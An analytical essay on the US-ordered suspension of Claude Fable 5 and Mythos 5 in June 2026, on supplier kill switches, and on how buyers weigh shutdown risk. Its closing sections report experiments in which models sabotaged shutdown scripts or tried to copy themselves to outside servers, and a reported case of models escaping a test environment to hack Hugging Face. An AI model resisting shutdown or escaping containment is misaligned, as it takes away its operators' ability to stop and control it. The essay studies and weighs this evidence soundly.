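Anthropic told the courts that it couldn't switch off the copies of Claude it had delivered to the Pentagon. It can switch off the models it hosts for everyone else, and on 12 June 2026 it disabled the two newest, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a US government order. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models.

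### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

The order arrived on Friday at 5:21 pm, Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping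 US Order* (2026) reports that the government at first issued no public statement, though an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and obeyed it the same evening. Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute to see when it would stop responding. He got his last reply at 9:57 pm and an error message at 9:59 (Willison, 2026), just over four and a half hours after the letter reached the company.

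The administration also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Dario Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. His resistance made almost no difference to customers once the government used its legal powers. Microsoft's pledge to its European customers has the same weakness.

### How a hosted model disappears

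Each request a customer's program sends to Anthropic names the model that should answer it. Anthropic withdraws a model by setting its servers to reject requests for it. Anthropic doesn't have to delete the model, so it can bring the model back quickly.

Anthropic also had to shut off the two models for customers who reach Claude through other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud business said in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Processing requests in a European data centre therefore did not protect European customers.

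People lost access to the model but generally kept what they had already made with it. Code that Fable 5 had written and saved to a customer's machine was still there. A program in the middle of a long task would have failed at its next request, unless its developer had written code to handle the model being unavailable. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them, the older Claude Opus 4.8.

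Switching models midway through a task isn't always safe, because the replacement may make different mistakes or use software tools differently. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to older models, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate a drop in quality. It said some of that work might have to go back to people. This advice was sensible, though Gartner makes money by advising worried executives.

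### Why Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality

Gartner also called this the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), but it overlooked Italy. The Italian data protection authority took action against ChatGPT in spring 2023, and OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while leaving it running elsewhere. OpenAI could do this because a user's internet address indicates their country fairly reliably.

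An IP address doesn't show the user's citizenship. Millions of foreign nationals live in the United States and have American addresses and bank cards, while millions of Americans live abroad. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. To comply and still serve Americans, it would have had to collect and check a document such as a passport from every user, and it said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

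Business accounts would have been harder still, because Anthropic often doesn't know who is using them. A company may give hundreds of employees access through one account, or build Claude into an app for its own customers. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has an agreement with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Only the employer could realistically sort those people by nationality.

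Export law explains why the government wrote the order this way. According to the law firm Steptoe, supplying a controlled technology to a foreign national abroad requires an export licence. American law can also treat giving the technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. These rules work fairly well for a factory that employs a few foreign engineers and knows their names. Steptoe suggested that, in the extreme case, international firms might have to decide by citizenship, rather than by job, which staff could use which AI tools. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

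Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it would have knowingly risked breaching export law by letting some foreigners through. Disabling the models for everyone was the cautious choice. It also gave American customers a reason to complain, which may have helped shorten the ban, though there is no evidence that Anthropic intended this.

### The return, with conditions

Mythos 5 was restored first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a group of American organisations, which Bove describes as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could do this because it had a short list of known customers. Foreign organisations in the same cybersecurity programme had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

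The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day through Anthropic's own services, and a little later through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic had added a stricter filter to Fable 5. The company admitted that the filter would block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and pass them to Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse. They may have been right about their own work, but the filter also addressed the government's stated objection, and most customers were still better off with a worse Fable 5 than with none.

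Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The changes Anthropic described concerned cybersecurity, which foreign customers also need. But a foreign government considering Fable 5 is unlikely to find Lutnick's wording reassuring.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a broad release. This should make sudden withdrawals less likely, because the government can raise objections sooner, but it doesn't guarantee foreigners access. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A customer that never receives a model doesn't have to rebuild anything, but may fall behind a competitor that has it.

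### Alarm among allies

Christophe Grudler and Aura Salla, the two European lawmakers who spoke of a kill switch, were reacting to this shutdown. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, says that other European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence and that Asian technology executives used the disruption to promote their own products. In Britain, Woodward and Rogoyski used the shutdown to argue that allies might need their own AI.

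The lawmakers' worries went beyond the export order. Salla told Reuters that repeated American threats against countries like Denmark had created mistrust that no rhetoric could dispel. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sympathised with the safety reasons for restricting the models. But he said Europeans feared that if their businesses came to rely on American AI, the United States could use it as an economic weapon, as it had used tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries.

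The June order does little to show that Washington intends to coerce Europe, for the reasons Reiners gave, and the government made no demand of any European country. But it is very good evidence that Washington can remove an AI model overnight. Europeans who warned of this before June had no example to cite.

### The State Department's case against the "kill switch"

In his cable of 16 July, Marco Rubio denied that there was a government "magic button" but didn't mention Anthropic or the June order. He mainly argued that "pausing narrow uses" of a powerful technology, or requiring 30 days of testing before release, is not a kill switch.

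The cable is right about testing. On 2 June President Trump asked AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for up to a month of cybersecurity tests before release. Such tests may delay a product, but the June order took away one that customers already had. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and people had started to build on it.

The order was also broad. It covered any use of either model by a foreigner, from searching for software flaws to translating a letter, and in practice it stopped everyone from using them.

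Rubio could have made a better argument from the details of the case. The Commerce Department had to write to Anthropic, whose staff took several hours to comply, because no official in Washington could turn Fable 5 off themselves. The order did not affect the rest of Anthropic's models, and the government lifted it after 18 days. The power used in June was much slower and narrower than a button that a president could press to stop all American software in Europe.

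But the government's legal power over Anthropic was enough to stop the product. For a customer whose work stopped that Friday night, it didn't matter whether an official or an engineer in San Francisco turned it off.

The cable also told diplomats to say that American companies could build other countries large, independent AI infrastructure with little risk of backdoors: "They build it. It's yours." But a country could own the building and every chip inside and still lose Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps the model's parameters. Removing backdoors wouldn't help either, since Fable 5 was withdrawn openly. A foreign government would be much safer with its own static copy, like the Pentagon's, but the infrastructure offer doesn't include one.

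Washington's campaign had also started before the shutdown. In February the administration ordered its diplomats to lobby against foreign rules on how American companies handle people's data, according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). The July cable grouped similar rules with network fees and content moderation laws under "so-called 'digital sovereignty'". Some of those measures may well be protectionist. Grouping them with the fear of a shutdown let the State Department argue against the weaker European policies without offering worried customers what they would want, such as a legal guarantee of notice before a cut-off.

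### What buyers changed

People who were angry about the shutdown are much easier to find than customers who left because of it. Social media users said that Anthropic had lost clients, but their posts don't prove this unless they include the clients' names or evidence of cancelled contracts.

The shutdown was also a fairly weak test of buyers' resolve. Gartner noted that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Customers could return to the model they had used the week before without leaving Anthropic. A shutdown of every Claude model after a year of use would have forced many more to choose a new supplier.

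European governments had begun reducing their dependence on American technology before the June 2026 shutdown, so its effect is hard to see. The European Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, and that October it invited bids for €180 million of sovereign cloud services. By then, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved its civil servants' email off Microsoft's software. In January 2026, France said its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service. These moves count as revealed resistance because they involve real purchases and inconvenience, but the shutdown can't have caused them. It may have made such policies easier to defend.

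The same problem affects figures on open-weight models. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, found that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Its users can easily switch models and often care about price, so they aren't typical. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models had 11 percent of business use in 2025, down from 19 percent in 2024. Any later increase could come from better or cheaper Chinese models as well as from fear of the US government.

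Reiners reported that the EU requested guaranteed access. Buyers who are about to leave a supplier don't usually ask for a longer commitment, so the request suggests that the EU wanted a more reliable supply of American models rather than to stop relying on them.

Buyers may also have reacted by seeking new contract terms, but these contracts are private, so outsiders wouldn't see how many had tried. Gartner told companies to check their contracts for terms covering a model becoming unavailable and for force majeure, the clause that excuses a supplier when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. A government order is a standard example of such an event, so a customer may have no claim to compensation. Large customers could negotiate for refunds or help with moving to another model, but a contract can't prevent the order itself.

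### The alternatives in late 2026

Customers can protect themselves from another shutdown in several ways, but the cheapest protect only against a narrow order like the one in June.

| Alternative | Was it unaffected by the June order? | Could a broader US order stop it? | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An older Claude model | Yes | Yes | Less capable, and from the same supplier |
| Another American company's hosted model | Yes | Yes | The customer has to adapt and retest its programs |
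| An open-weight model on an American cloud | Yes | Yes, by cutting off the cloud account | The customer needs somewhere else to run its copy |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own servers | Yes | Not remotely | Less capable than the best closed models, and needs hardware and staff |

Only the last option removes the developer's switch, whether the developer is Chinese, European or American, but a developer can still keep its next model closed.

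The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading American closed models. But when Anthropic investigated the report that had led to the June order, it found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. A customer may therefore lose little by switching to an open-weight model for routine work. It would lose more on long or difficult tasks, where a few months of progress can decide whether a model finishes the job.

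Running a large model also takes a lot of equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's original Kimi K2, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so even a server with eight of them (1,128 gigabytes) has little room left for users' requests. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large organisation would need many. The customer can compress the model to fit on less hardware, but this usually reduces its quality somewhat. A European buyer that runs its own model to escape American control will probably still buy its chips from Nvidia, an American company.

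Beijing can't send commands to a Chinese model running on a disconnected server, but the model could still contain hidden behaviour like that in Anthropic's sleeper agent experiments. Some governments that removed Huawei from their networks won't want to use a Chinese model on official documents. They could instead use a model from Mistral, a French company that publishes some of its models, and accept a larger gap in capability.

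Giving up the best closed models altogether would make little sense for most companies. The June shutdown cut off customers' access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. A company that had permanently switched to a weaker model to avoid that interruption would have had the weaker model all year. It could do better by using the closed model every day and keeping a tested open-weight model ready for emergencies.

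If many customers do this, their resistance will barely appear in market shares, because Anthropic and its American rivals will keep nearly all the business until a shutdown. Spending on backup systems and tests of how quickly companies can switch would be better evidence, but few companies publish either. A fallback a few months behind the closed models can take over most of today's tasks, but if that gap grows, companies will build more work around things only the closed models can do, and they will have no backup for that work.

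## What separates rejected switches from accepted ones

Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to the model they had used the week before, but Ukrainian drone units had no good replacement for SpaceX's satellite internet. The table compares the main cases by whether the buyer had a good replacement and by five other features. "Possible loss" means what the buyer could lose from one use of the switch.

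| Case | Who holds the switch | Disclosed? | Trigger | What the buyer gets in return | Possible loss | Outside option | What buyers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone activation lock | The owner, and Apple | Yes | Setup without the owner's password | Protection from theft | One phone | Good: turn the lock off | Mostly kept it |
| Solar systems in Uganda | The lender | Yes | A missed payment | A loan | Light at home | Poor: often no loan | About six in seven would-be borrowers accepted |
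| Starter interrupters | The lender | Usually | A missed payment, or a mistake | A car loan | A car, perhaps a job | Poor: often no car | Accepted them |
| Deere tractors | Deere and its dealers | Partly | Some faults and new parts | Little | Part of a harvest | Fair: other brands with similar locks | Kept buying, sued and lobbied |
| Newag trains | Unproven; Newag denies adding locks | No | Location, date or standing still | Nothing | Trains out of service | Poor: few makers | Kept buying |
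| Yutong buses | Yutong | A buyer's test found it | None stated | Remote updates | A bus fleet | Good: cut the connection | Kept the buses, began filtering signals |
| Crypto AG (spying only) | The CIA and BND | No | None needed | Nothing | State secrets | Poor for most | Mostly kept buying |
| Huawei in 5G | Huawei, under Chinese law | Access yes, orders no | An order from Beijing | Cheap equipment, remote repair | A national network | Good: Ericsson or Nokia | Several governments banned it; operators objected |
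| Nvidia H20 | No evidence of a switch | Nvidia denies one | None known | Strong chips | AI services | Fair: weaker Chinese chips | Officials discouraged purchases; companies still wanted Nvidia chips |
| F-35 | The US government, through supplies | Yes | A decision in Washington | A stealth fighter and support | Much of an air force | Fair to poor | Kept signed contracts; Spain looked elsewhere |
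| SpaceX satellite links in Ukraine | SpaceX, perhaps Washington | Not beforehand | Disputed | Internet access at the front | Drone missions | Poor | Protested and kept using them |
| Microsoft at the ICC | Microsoft, under US sanctions law | Partly | Sanctions | Familiar office software | Email and documents | Fair: open-source software | Decided to replace it |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Nobody, for delivered copies | Usage limits, yes | None; the model may refuse tasks | A leading AI model | A failed operation | Good: rival developers | Excluded Anthropic |
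| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, under US law | Yes, as part of hosting | A US export order | A leading AI model without the hardware | 18 days of one model | Good: older or rival models | Mostly stayed, as far as outsiders can tell |

Whether a switch was disclosed doesn't predict very well whether buyers accepted it. Governments banned Huawei although its maintenance access was no secret, and a Polish region bought more Newag trains after the hidden locks had become national news. The size of the possible loss doesn't predict acceptance either, since buyers have accepted the risk of losing an air force, and few losses would be worse.

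Buyers most readily accept switches that bring them something, such as a loan, and that have a narrow trigger they can often avoid, for example by paying on time. They complain most about switches that a foreign government could order somebody to use, for reasons it doesn't have to state in advance. But buyers who complained usually refused to buy only if they had a usable alternative, so the available alternatives explain more of the purchases than who controls the switch or what triggers it.

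### The expected-loss rule

A buyer can combine most of these features in a simple rule. It should refuse the product if

pL > c + b,

where p is the yearly chance that somebody disables the product, L is the loss from one shutdown, c is the extra yearly cost of the alternative, and b is the yearly benefit that the switch itself brings, such as protection from theft. If the alternative is a worse product, c includes the value of the lost quality.

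In an invented example, a company uses a service worth 100,000 a day. A shutdown has a 5 percent chance of happening each year and would last 18 days, as the June order did. An alternative that nobody can shut down costs 40,000 more a year, and the switch brings the company no benefit. Without a fallback, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 18 × 100,000 = 90,000 a year.

- If a fallback keeps 80 percent of the service's value during the shutdown, the expected loss is 18,000, which is less than 40,000, so the company stays.
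- If the fallback keeps only 20 percent, the expected loss is 72,000, and the company leaves.

The company is indifferent between staying and leaving if the fallback keeps about 56 percent. If it starts with the poor fallback, it should pay up to 22,000 a year for the good one, because staying would then cost no more than leaving, which costs 40,000.

The rule is hard to use because nobody knows p, the yearly chance of a shutdown. With the poor fallback, the company should leave if p is above about 3 percent, and with the good one, if it is above about 11 percent. Few people could confidently say whether the chance of a government order is 3 percent or 11 percent. But a company can test its fallback, so improving it will often be more useful than arguing about the probability.

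The buyer should also count only the risk that the alternative removes. For example, Canada would still need American engine parts if it bought the Gripen. Averaging the risk over many years suits a company that can absorb a bad year, but not a country that might lose its air defence during an invasion.

### Threats that work without a shutdown

The rule assumes that nothing the buyer does affects whether a shutdown happens. But as *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2025) points out, the target of a threat can avoid the harm by doing what is demanded. A state that controls a switch may therefore get what it wants just by threatening to use it.

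A buyer that believes a shutdown threat will give up anything that costs it less than the shutdown would. In the example, a shutdown costs the company 360,000 even with the good fallback. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year that somebody threatens a shutdown and demands a concession worth nearly that much. This adds almost 36,000 a year to the cost of depending on the service, which brings the total to about 54,000, and the company should now leave. If it stays and gives in to the threats, its service may never go down, so uninterrupted service doesn't show that the switch was harmless.

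Farrell and Newman, whose "chokepoint effect" came up in section 1, explain how states gain this power over networks that companies built for other reasons. One of their main examples began with buyer resistance. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York developed its own system for payment messages between banks. Competitors worried about depending on it, so a group of European and American banks built a cooperative called SWIFT. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks had avoided one supplier's switch, but the network they built gave governments a much bigger one. Governments could cut a country's banks off from most of the world by giving orders to one organisation, as the EU did to Iranian banks in 2012.

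Leaving such a network is also harder than leaving a supplier, because a payment system is of little use to a bank if other banks don't use it. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network until the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits. This is close to the expected-loss rule, except that how well a state would do outside the network depends on how many others leave with it.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) that this power makes states more likely to attempt coercion but doesn't guarantee that they succeed. American financial sanctions hadn't won concessions from Iran or Venezuela, and many attempts fail because the targets see them coming and prepare. The company in the example therefore has good reason to put a lower figure on the threat. American allies have less reason for comfort, because Drezner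 also notes that secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with the main target, did work against European allies.

A state's threat is more believable if carrying it out would do that state little harm. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates what would happen if pairs of countries stopped trading. If Canada and the United States did so, Canada would lose about a tenth of its economic activity and the United States about 1 percent or less. Bhattathiripad and Veetil criticise earlier work, including Farrell and Newman's, for judging dependence by how much countries trade rather than by how well they could replace what they lost. Ease of replacement is the right thing to measure, though the criticism is a little unfair to Farrell and Newman, who mostly traced how particular networks grew.

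It also suggests a fairly cheap defence. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the damage a state can threaten is proportional to

ln(1/(1 − Ω)),

where Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on inputs the state can cut off. This comes to 3.0 if the share is 95 percent and 1.9 if it is 85 percent, so moving a tenth of the spending elsewhere removes more than a third of the threatened damage. The formula assumes that other inputs can partly replace the missing ones. It might apply to a country that buys some of its computing from a second supplier, but not to an air force that has a second source for only some of an F-35's essential parts.

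### Promises that cost something to break

A supplier can reassure buyers by giving a "hostage", something of value that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983), which studies such arrangements between companies, describes hostages as one way to make a commitment credible. It distinguishes commitments, in which both sides act to safeguard a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

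The lock on a Ugandan solar system is a hostage that the borrower gives the lender. It works well partly because the household values the light highly, while the lender earns nothing from a locked system and so has little reason to lock it without cause. But a government in a serious dispute with a customer might gain a great deal by grounding the customer's fighters. Microsoft's escrow of its code is a hostage from the supplier, since Microsoft would lose some control over the code if a court made it suspend service. Microsoft risks much less by promising to fight a suspension order in court.

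Governments might also benefit from giving hostages. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a second model, in which a dominant state can keep more power by committing itself to limit coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build their own alternatives. Without such limits, states forgo useful investments for fear that another state would use them to demand political concessions, as *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie, 2014) describes. On this view, the EU's request for guaranteed access to American AI was also an opportunity for Washington to keep more of its power.

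A hostage is useful only if the other side would actually collect it. Threats to cut off a customer have the same problem, because carrying them out also hurts the seller. States that deal with many countries still have some reason to follow through, because the other countries will see whether they do.

In their 1996 article *Bad for Practice*, the management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran objected more broadly that Williamson's theory assumes people will exploit each other when they can, and that controls based on this assumption can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. They were writing mainly about how companies manage employees, but a supplier may also become less cooperative if its customer treats it as a likely saboteur. This objection is weaker when the buyer trusts the supplier but fears the supplier's government.

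### The cases that fit worst

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic fits the pattern worst. The Pentagon rejected a supplier that couldn't switch off a delivered model and turned to one that said it would run its own safety systems in the cloud. The expected-loss rule can explain this only if L includes losses from a model refusing a lawful task. Even then, the explanation is incomplete, because the dispute was mostly about who would decide which uses to allow.

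Denmark is also a difficult case for the rule. It had more reason than any other F-35 buyer to expect an American threat, yet it ordered 16 more of the jets. The rule can account for this because Denmark already depended on the F-35. But adjusting an unknown p or c would let the rule explain almost any purchase, so its fit with this one is weak evidence for it.

Crypto AG's customers stayed with the company even though its machines could expose their secrets and the backdoor gave them no benefit. They couldn't have applied the rule properly because they didn't know p, and the company's repairs and denials kept their estimates of it too low. Newag's recent customers knew much more, but they could protect themselves through the contract without changing suppliers.

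In several cases "the buyer" was two parties that disagreed. European mobile operators wanted Huawei's equipment and Chinese technology companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but their governments objected.

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), a paper on how states use economic pressure, criticises Farrell and Newman for not explaining how outside pressure changes a country's policy through its domestic politics. This matters here because a threat aimed at a government may reach it first through companies that want to keep buying.

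According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, states at war tend to stop trading with the enemy in goods essential to key industries only when the war threatens their survival. ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* proposes a stricter rule for Europe, even with allies: rely on them only for things it can replace and never for things they can switch off. This rule ignores both how likely a shutdown is and what Europe would lose by guarding against it. Europe would have to give up many products that nobody is likely to disable.

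### Selection and mixed motives

These cases aren't a representative sample. Most became public because somebody complained, sued or investigated, so they leave out buyers who quietly chose another product, switches that suppliers decided not to build because they expected customers to refuse them, and threats that worked in private.

The features also tend to come together. A lender's lock usually has a narrow trigger, a small possible loss and a clear benefit, while a foreign supplier's control over a phone network has none of these. Comparing the two therefore can't show which feature led buyers to accept one and reject the other. Of these cases, only the Uganda experiment varied the lock while keeping the rest of the loan the same, and its participants had already accepted one lock.

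Security motives are just as hard to separate from protectionist ones. In Clayton and colleagues' 2026 model, a government that wants its companies to be able to resist a foreign threat will subsidise domestic suppliers or restrict foreign ones, and a government that only wants to help domestic suppliers will do the same.

A buyer's refusal is stronger evidence of an objection to the switch when the buyer has no industry of its own to protect. The United States had no such industry when it excluded Huawei, and the International Criminal Court has no software industry. The court's decision to replace Microsoft's products is therefore one of the clearest cases of a buyer leaving because of a switch.

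## How shutting down deployed AI differs from disabling a product

If buyers of AI behaved as the International Criminal Court did with Microsoft's office software, they would support a worrying argument:

1. Buyers penalise products that a supplier can switch off.
2. An AI developer's power to shut down a deployed model is a switch of this kind.
3. So buyers will penalise models that the developer can shut down.
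4. So competition will favour AI that is harder to shut down.

If this is right, a developer that keeps the ability to stop a dangerous model will lose business to one that doesn't.

### What AI buyers already accept

Phone locks show that buyers don't penalise every remote kill switch. But a developer's power to shut down a hosted model resembles the switches buyers have resisted, because a foreign government can order the developer to use it. It is therefore safer to assume only that buyers will count the switch against a model if they fear the developer's government and have a usable alternative.

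Buyers may not give the risk of a remote shutdown much weight, because AI customers already live with planned shutdowns. Developers often retire a hosted model within a year or two of releasing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were attached to GPT-4o, one of the models removed, and complained so loudly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about a day. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business customers usually get longer notice and a newer model to move to, but they got no notice in the June 2026 shutdown.

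### A switch nobody had to add

Deere's engineers had to write the code that locks a tractor, but a developer that hosts a model can cut off access without building anything extra. The developer can't remove that ability and still provide the same hosted service. It would have to give the customer a copy of the model, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, or publish the model's parameters (weights) for everyone.

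Developers have strong reasons not to put a model's weights on customers' servers or publish them. The weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and each copy on a customer's server is another that somebody could steal. Publishing the weights lets other companies sell the same model for less. So even if many buyers dislike the remote kill switch, competition won't quickly remove it from the best models.

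The argument is more convincing for a small group of customers. Armies, intelligence agencies and power grid operators have the best reasons to insist on their own copies, and some are important enough to get them. Their AI could also do the most damage if it went wrong. Competition might therefore remove developers' control over the systems where a shutdown would matter most, even if they keep control of most AI.

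A developer can also change a hosted model's behaviour without stopping it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Business customers can often choose a fixed version of a model, but the developer can still change the filters around it, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. A promise never to shut a model down would therefore protect a buyer less than it seems to. But a developer that finds a danger can often block one account or one function, which disrupts other customers much less than a full shutdown.

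### The grounding of the 737 MAX 9

A shutdown can also protect people who never bought the product, in which case it looks more like a safety recall than hold-up. Aviation regulators have a well-tested power of this kind. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded about 171 aircraft with an emergency airworthiness directive. Such a directive identifies the aircraft and the danger, and operators may not fly the aircraft until they have done what it requires. On 24 January the FAA approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it had passed.

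Fable 5 was also under government controls for 18 days. Airlines complained about Boeing's workmanship, but they didn't look for a manufacturer whose aircraft the FAA couldn't ground. One reason is that the FAA can ground every type that American airlines fly. Another is that airlines benefit from this power, because fewer people would fly if nobody could ground a dangerous aircraft. The FAA also named the defect publicly and told the airlines how to end the grounding. Alaska Airlines put its lost profit at about $160 million, and Boeing paid it roughly that much in compensation.

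The power to ground aircraft doesn't look like one country's weapon either. After two fatal crashes of another version of the 737 MAX, China grounded it on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The June order to Anthropic, by contrast, gave no details of the security concern and barred people by nationality, and customers had no manufacturer obliged to compensate them.

The case for a recall power over AI rests on harm to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could carry out complex attacks. A company choosing an AI model has little reason to pay to protect outsiders like Hugging Face, just as mobile operators had little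 reason to pay to protect hospitals when they chose Huawei. Buyers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how much control developers should keep.

Shutting down an open-weight model is harder than grounding an aircraft. An airworthiness directive binds airlines, and the FAA knows which airline has each aircraft. A government could similarly order companies to stop using an open-weight model, and most would obey. But nobody keeps a register of the copies, and a criminal who has downloaded one can make more.

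### Who can stop the AI

"Shutdown" can refer to three separate properties: the developer can stop the AI, the buyer can stop it, and the AI accepts being stopped. The last is part of corrigibility.

The company that runs Denmark's electricity grid might want an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to reroute power when lines fail. It might well refuse a model hosted by an American company, because the US government could order it shut off during a dispute over Greenland. But its engineers would insist on being able to stop the agent themselves if it misread a sensor and began disconnecting towns. They would also want an agent that didn't work around them, for example by restarting itself because it had been told to keep the power on. So the company would reject the developer's switch but pay for its own switch and for an agent that doesn't resist being stopped.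 It could run its own copy of a model, give the control room a way to cut it off, and practise running the grid by hand.

| | Hosted closed model | Closed model delivered as a copy | Open-weight model on the buyer's servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the developer stop it? | Yes | Not remotely, but it can withhold new versions | Not remotely, but it can keep its next model closed |
| Can the buyer stop it? | Yes, for its own use | Yes | Yes |
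| Does the AI accept being stopped? | Depends on its training | Depends on its training | Depends on its training, which the buyer can change |

When buyers leave a product because a foreign developer can switch it off, that doesn't mean they favour AI that resists shutdown. An agent that ignored its own operators would be very hard to sell to a power company. The worrying argument depends on treating freedom from a foreign developer's switch and resistance to shutdown as the same property.

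But a shutdown control held by the buyer doesn't protect anyone from the buyer. A gang that uses an AI agent for fraud won't want to stop it while it is making money, and neither will a company whose agent profitably breaks the law. The developer can cut them off if it hosts the model, but if they run their own copy, the police have to find the computer it runs on.

### Models that sabotaged a shutdown in tests

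A tractor can't act to keep itself running, but some AI models have acted to keep themselves running in experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had models work through maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

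Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that conflicting instructions could explain this, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. The wording made a large difference, but several models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Oddly, they were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business typically writes for its agent.

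The confusion explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model with no wish to survive can still disable a stop if it treats the stop as an obstacle to its task. This is the most plausible way for competition to produce AI that resists shutdown. Buyers pay for agents that get past obstacles and finish long tasks, and training that rewards finishing might also teach a model to get past a shutdown, although no buyer asked for that. Buyers would penalise this fault only if they found it before the purchase.

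None of this shows that a model can resist its developer. In Palisade's experiment, the model could edit a script on one computer, but it couldn't make OpenAI keep answering requests. To keep running without OpenAI, it would need a copy of its own weights and somewhere else to run them. In a statement included in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says that advanced models have tried to copy themselves onto outside servers in controlled testing. Tests published in 2024 by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, fit that description, but the researchers had set up the opportunity, the weights were fake, and in most of the tests the model had been told to pursue its goal at all costs.

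### A stop that customers can buy

On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch", controlled by the customer, for businesses that use AI agents. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that the software can detect what an agent is doing, but a person has to decide whether to cut the agent off and whether to restore it later.

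An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends requests to a model to decide what to do next. A business can route those requests through a gateway, a program that checks and forwards them. CrowdStrike's switch makes the gateway stop forwarding one agent's requests. The agent then gets no more decisions from the model, while the model's developer keeps serving everyone else.

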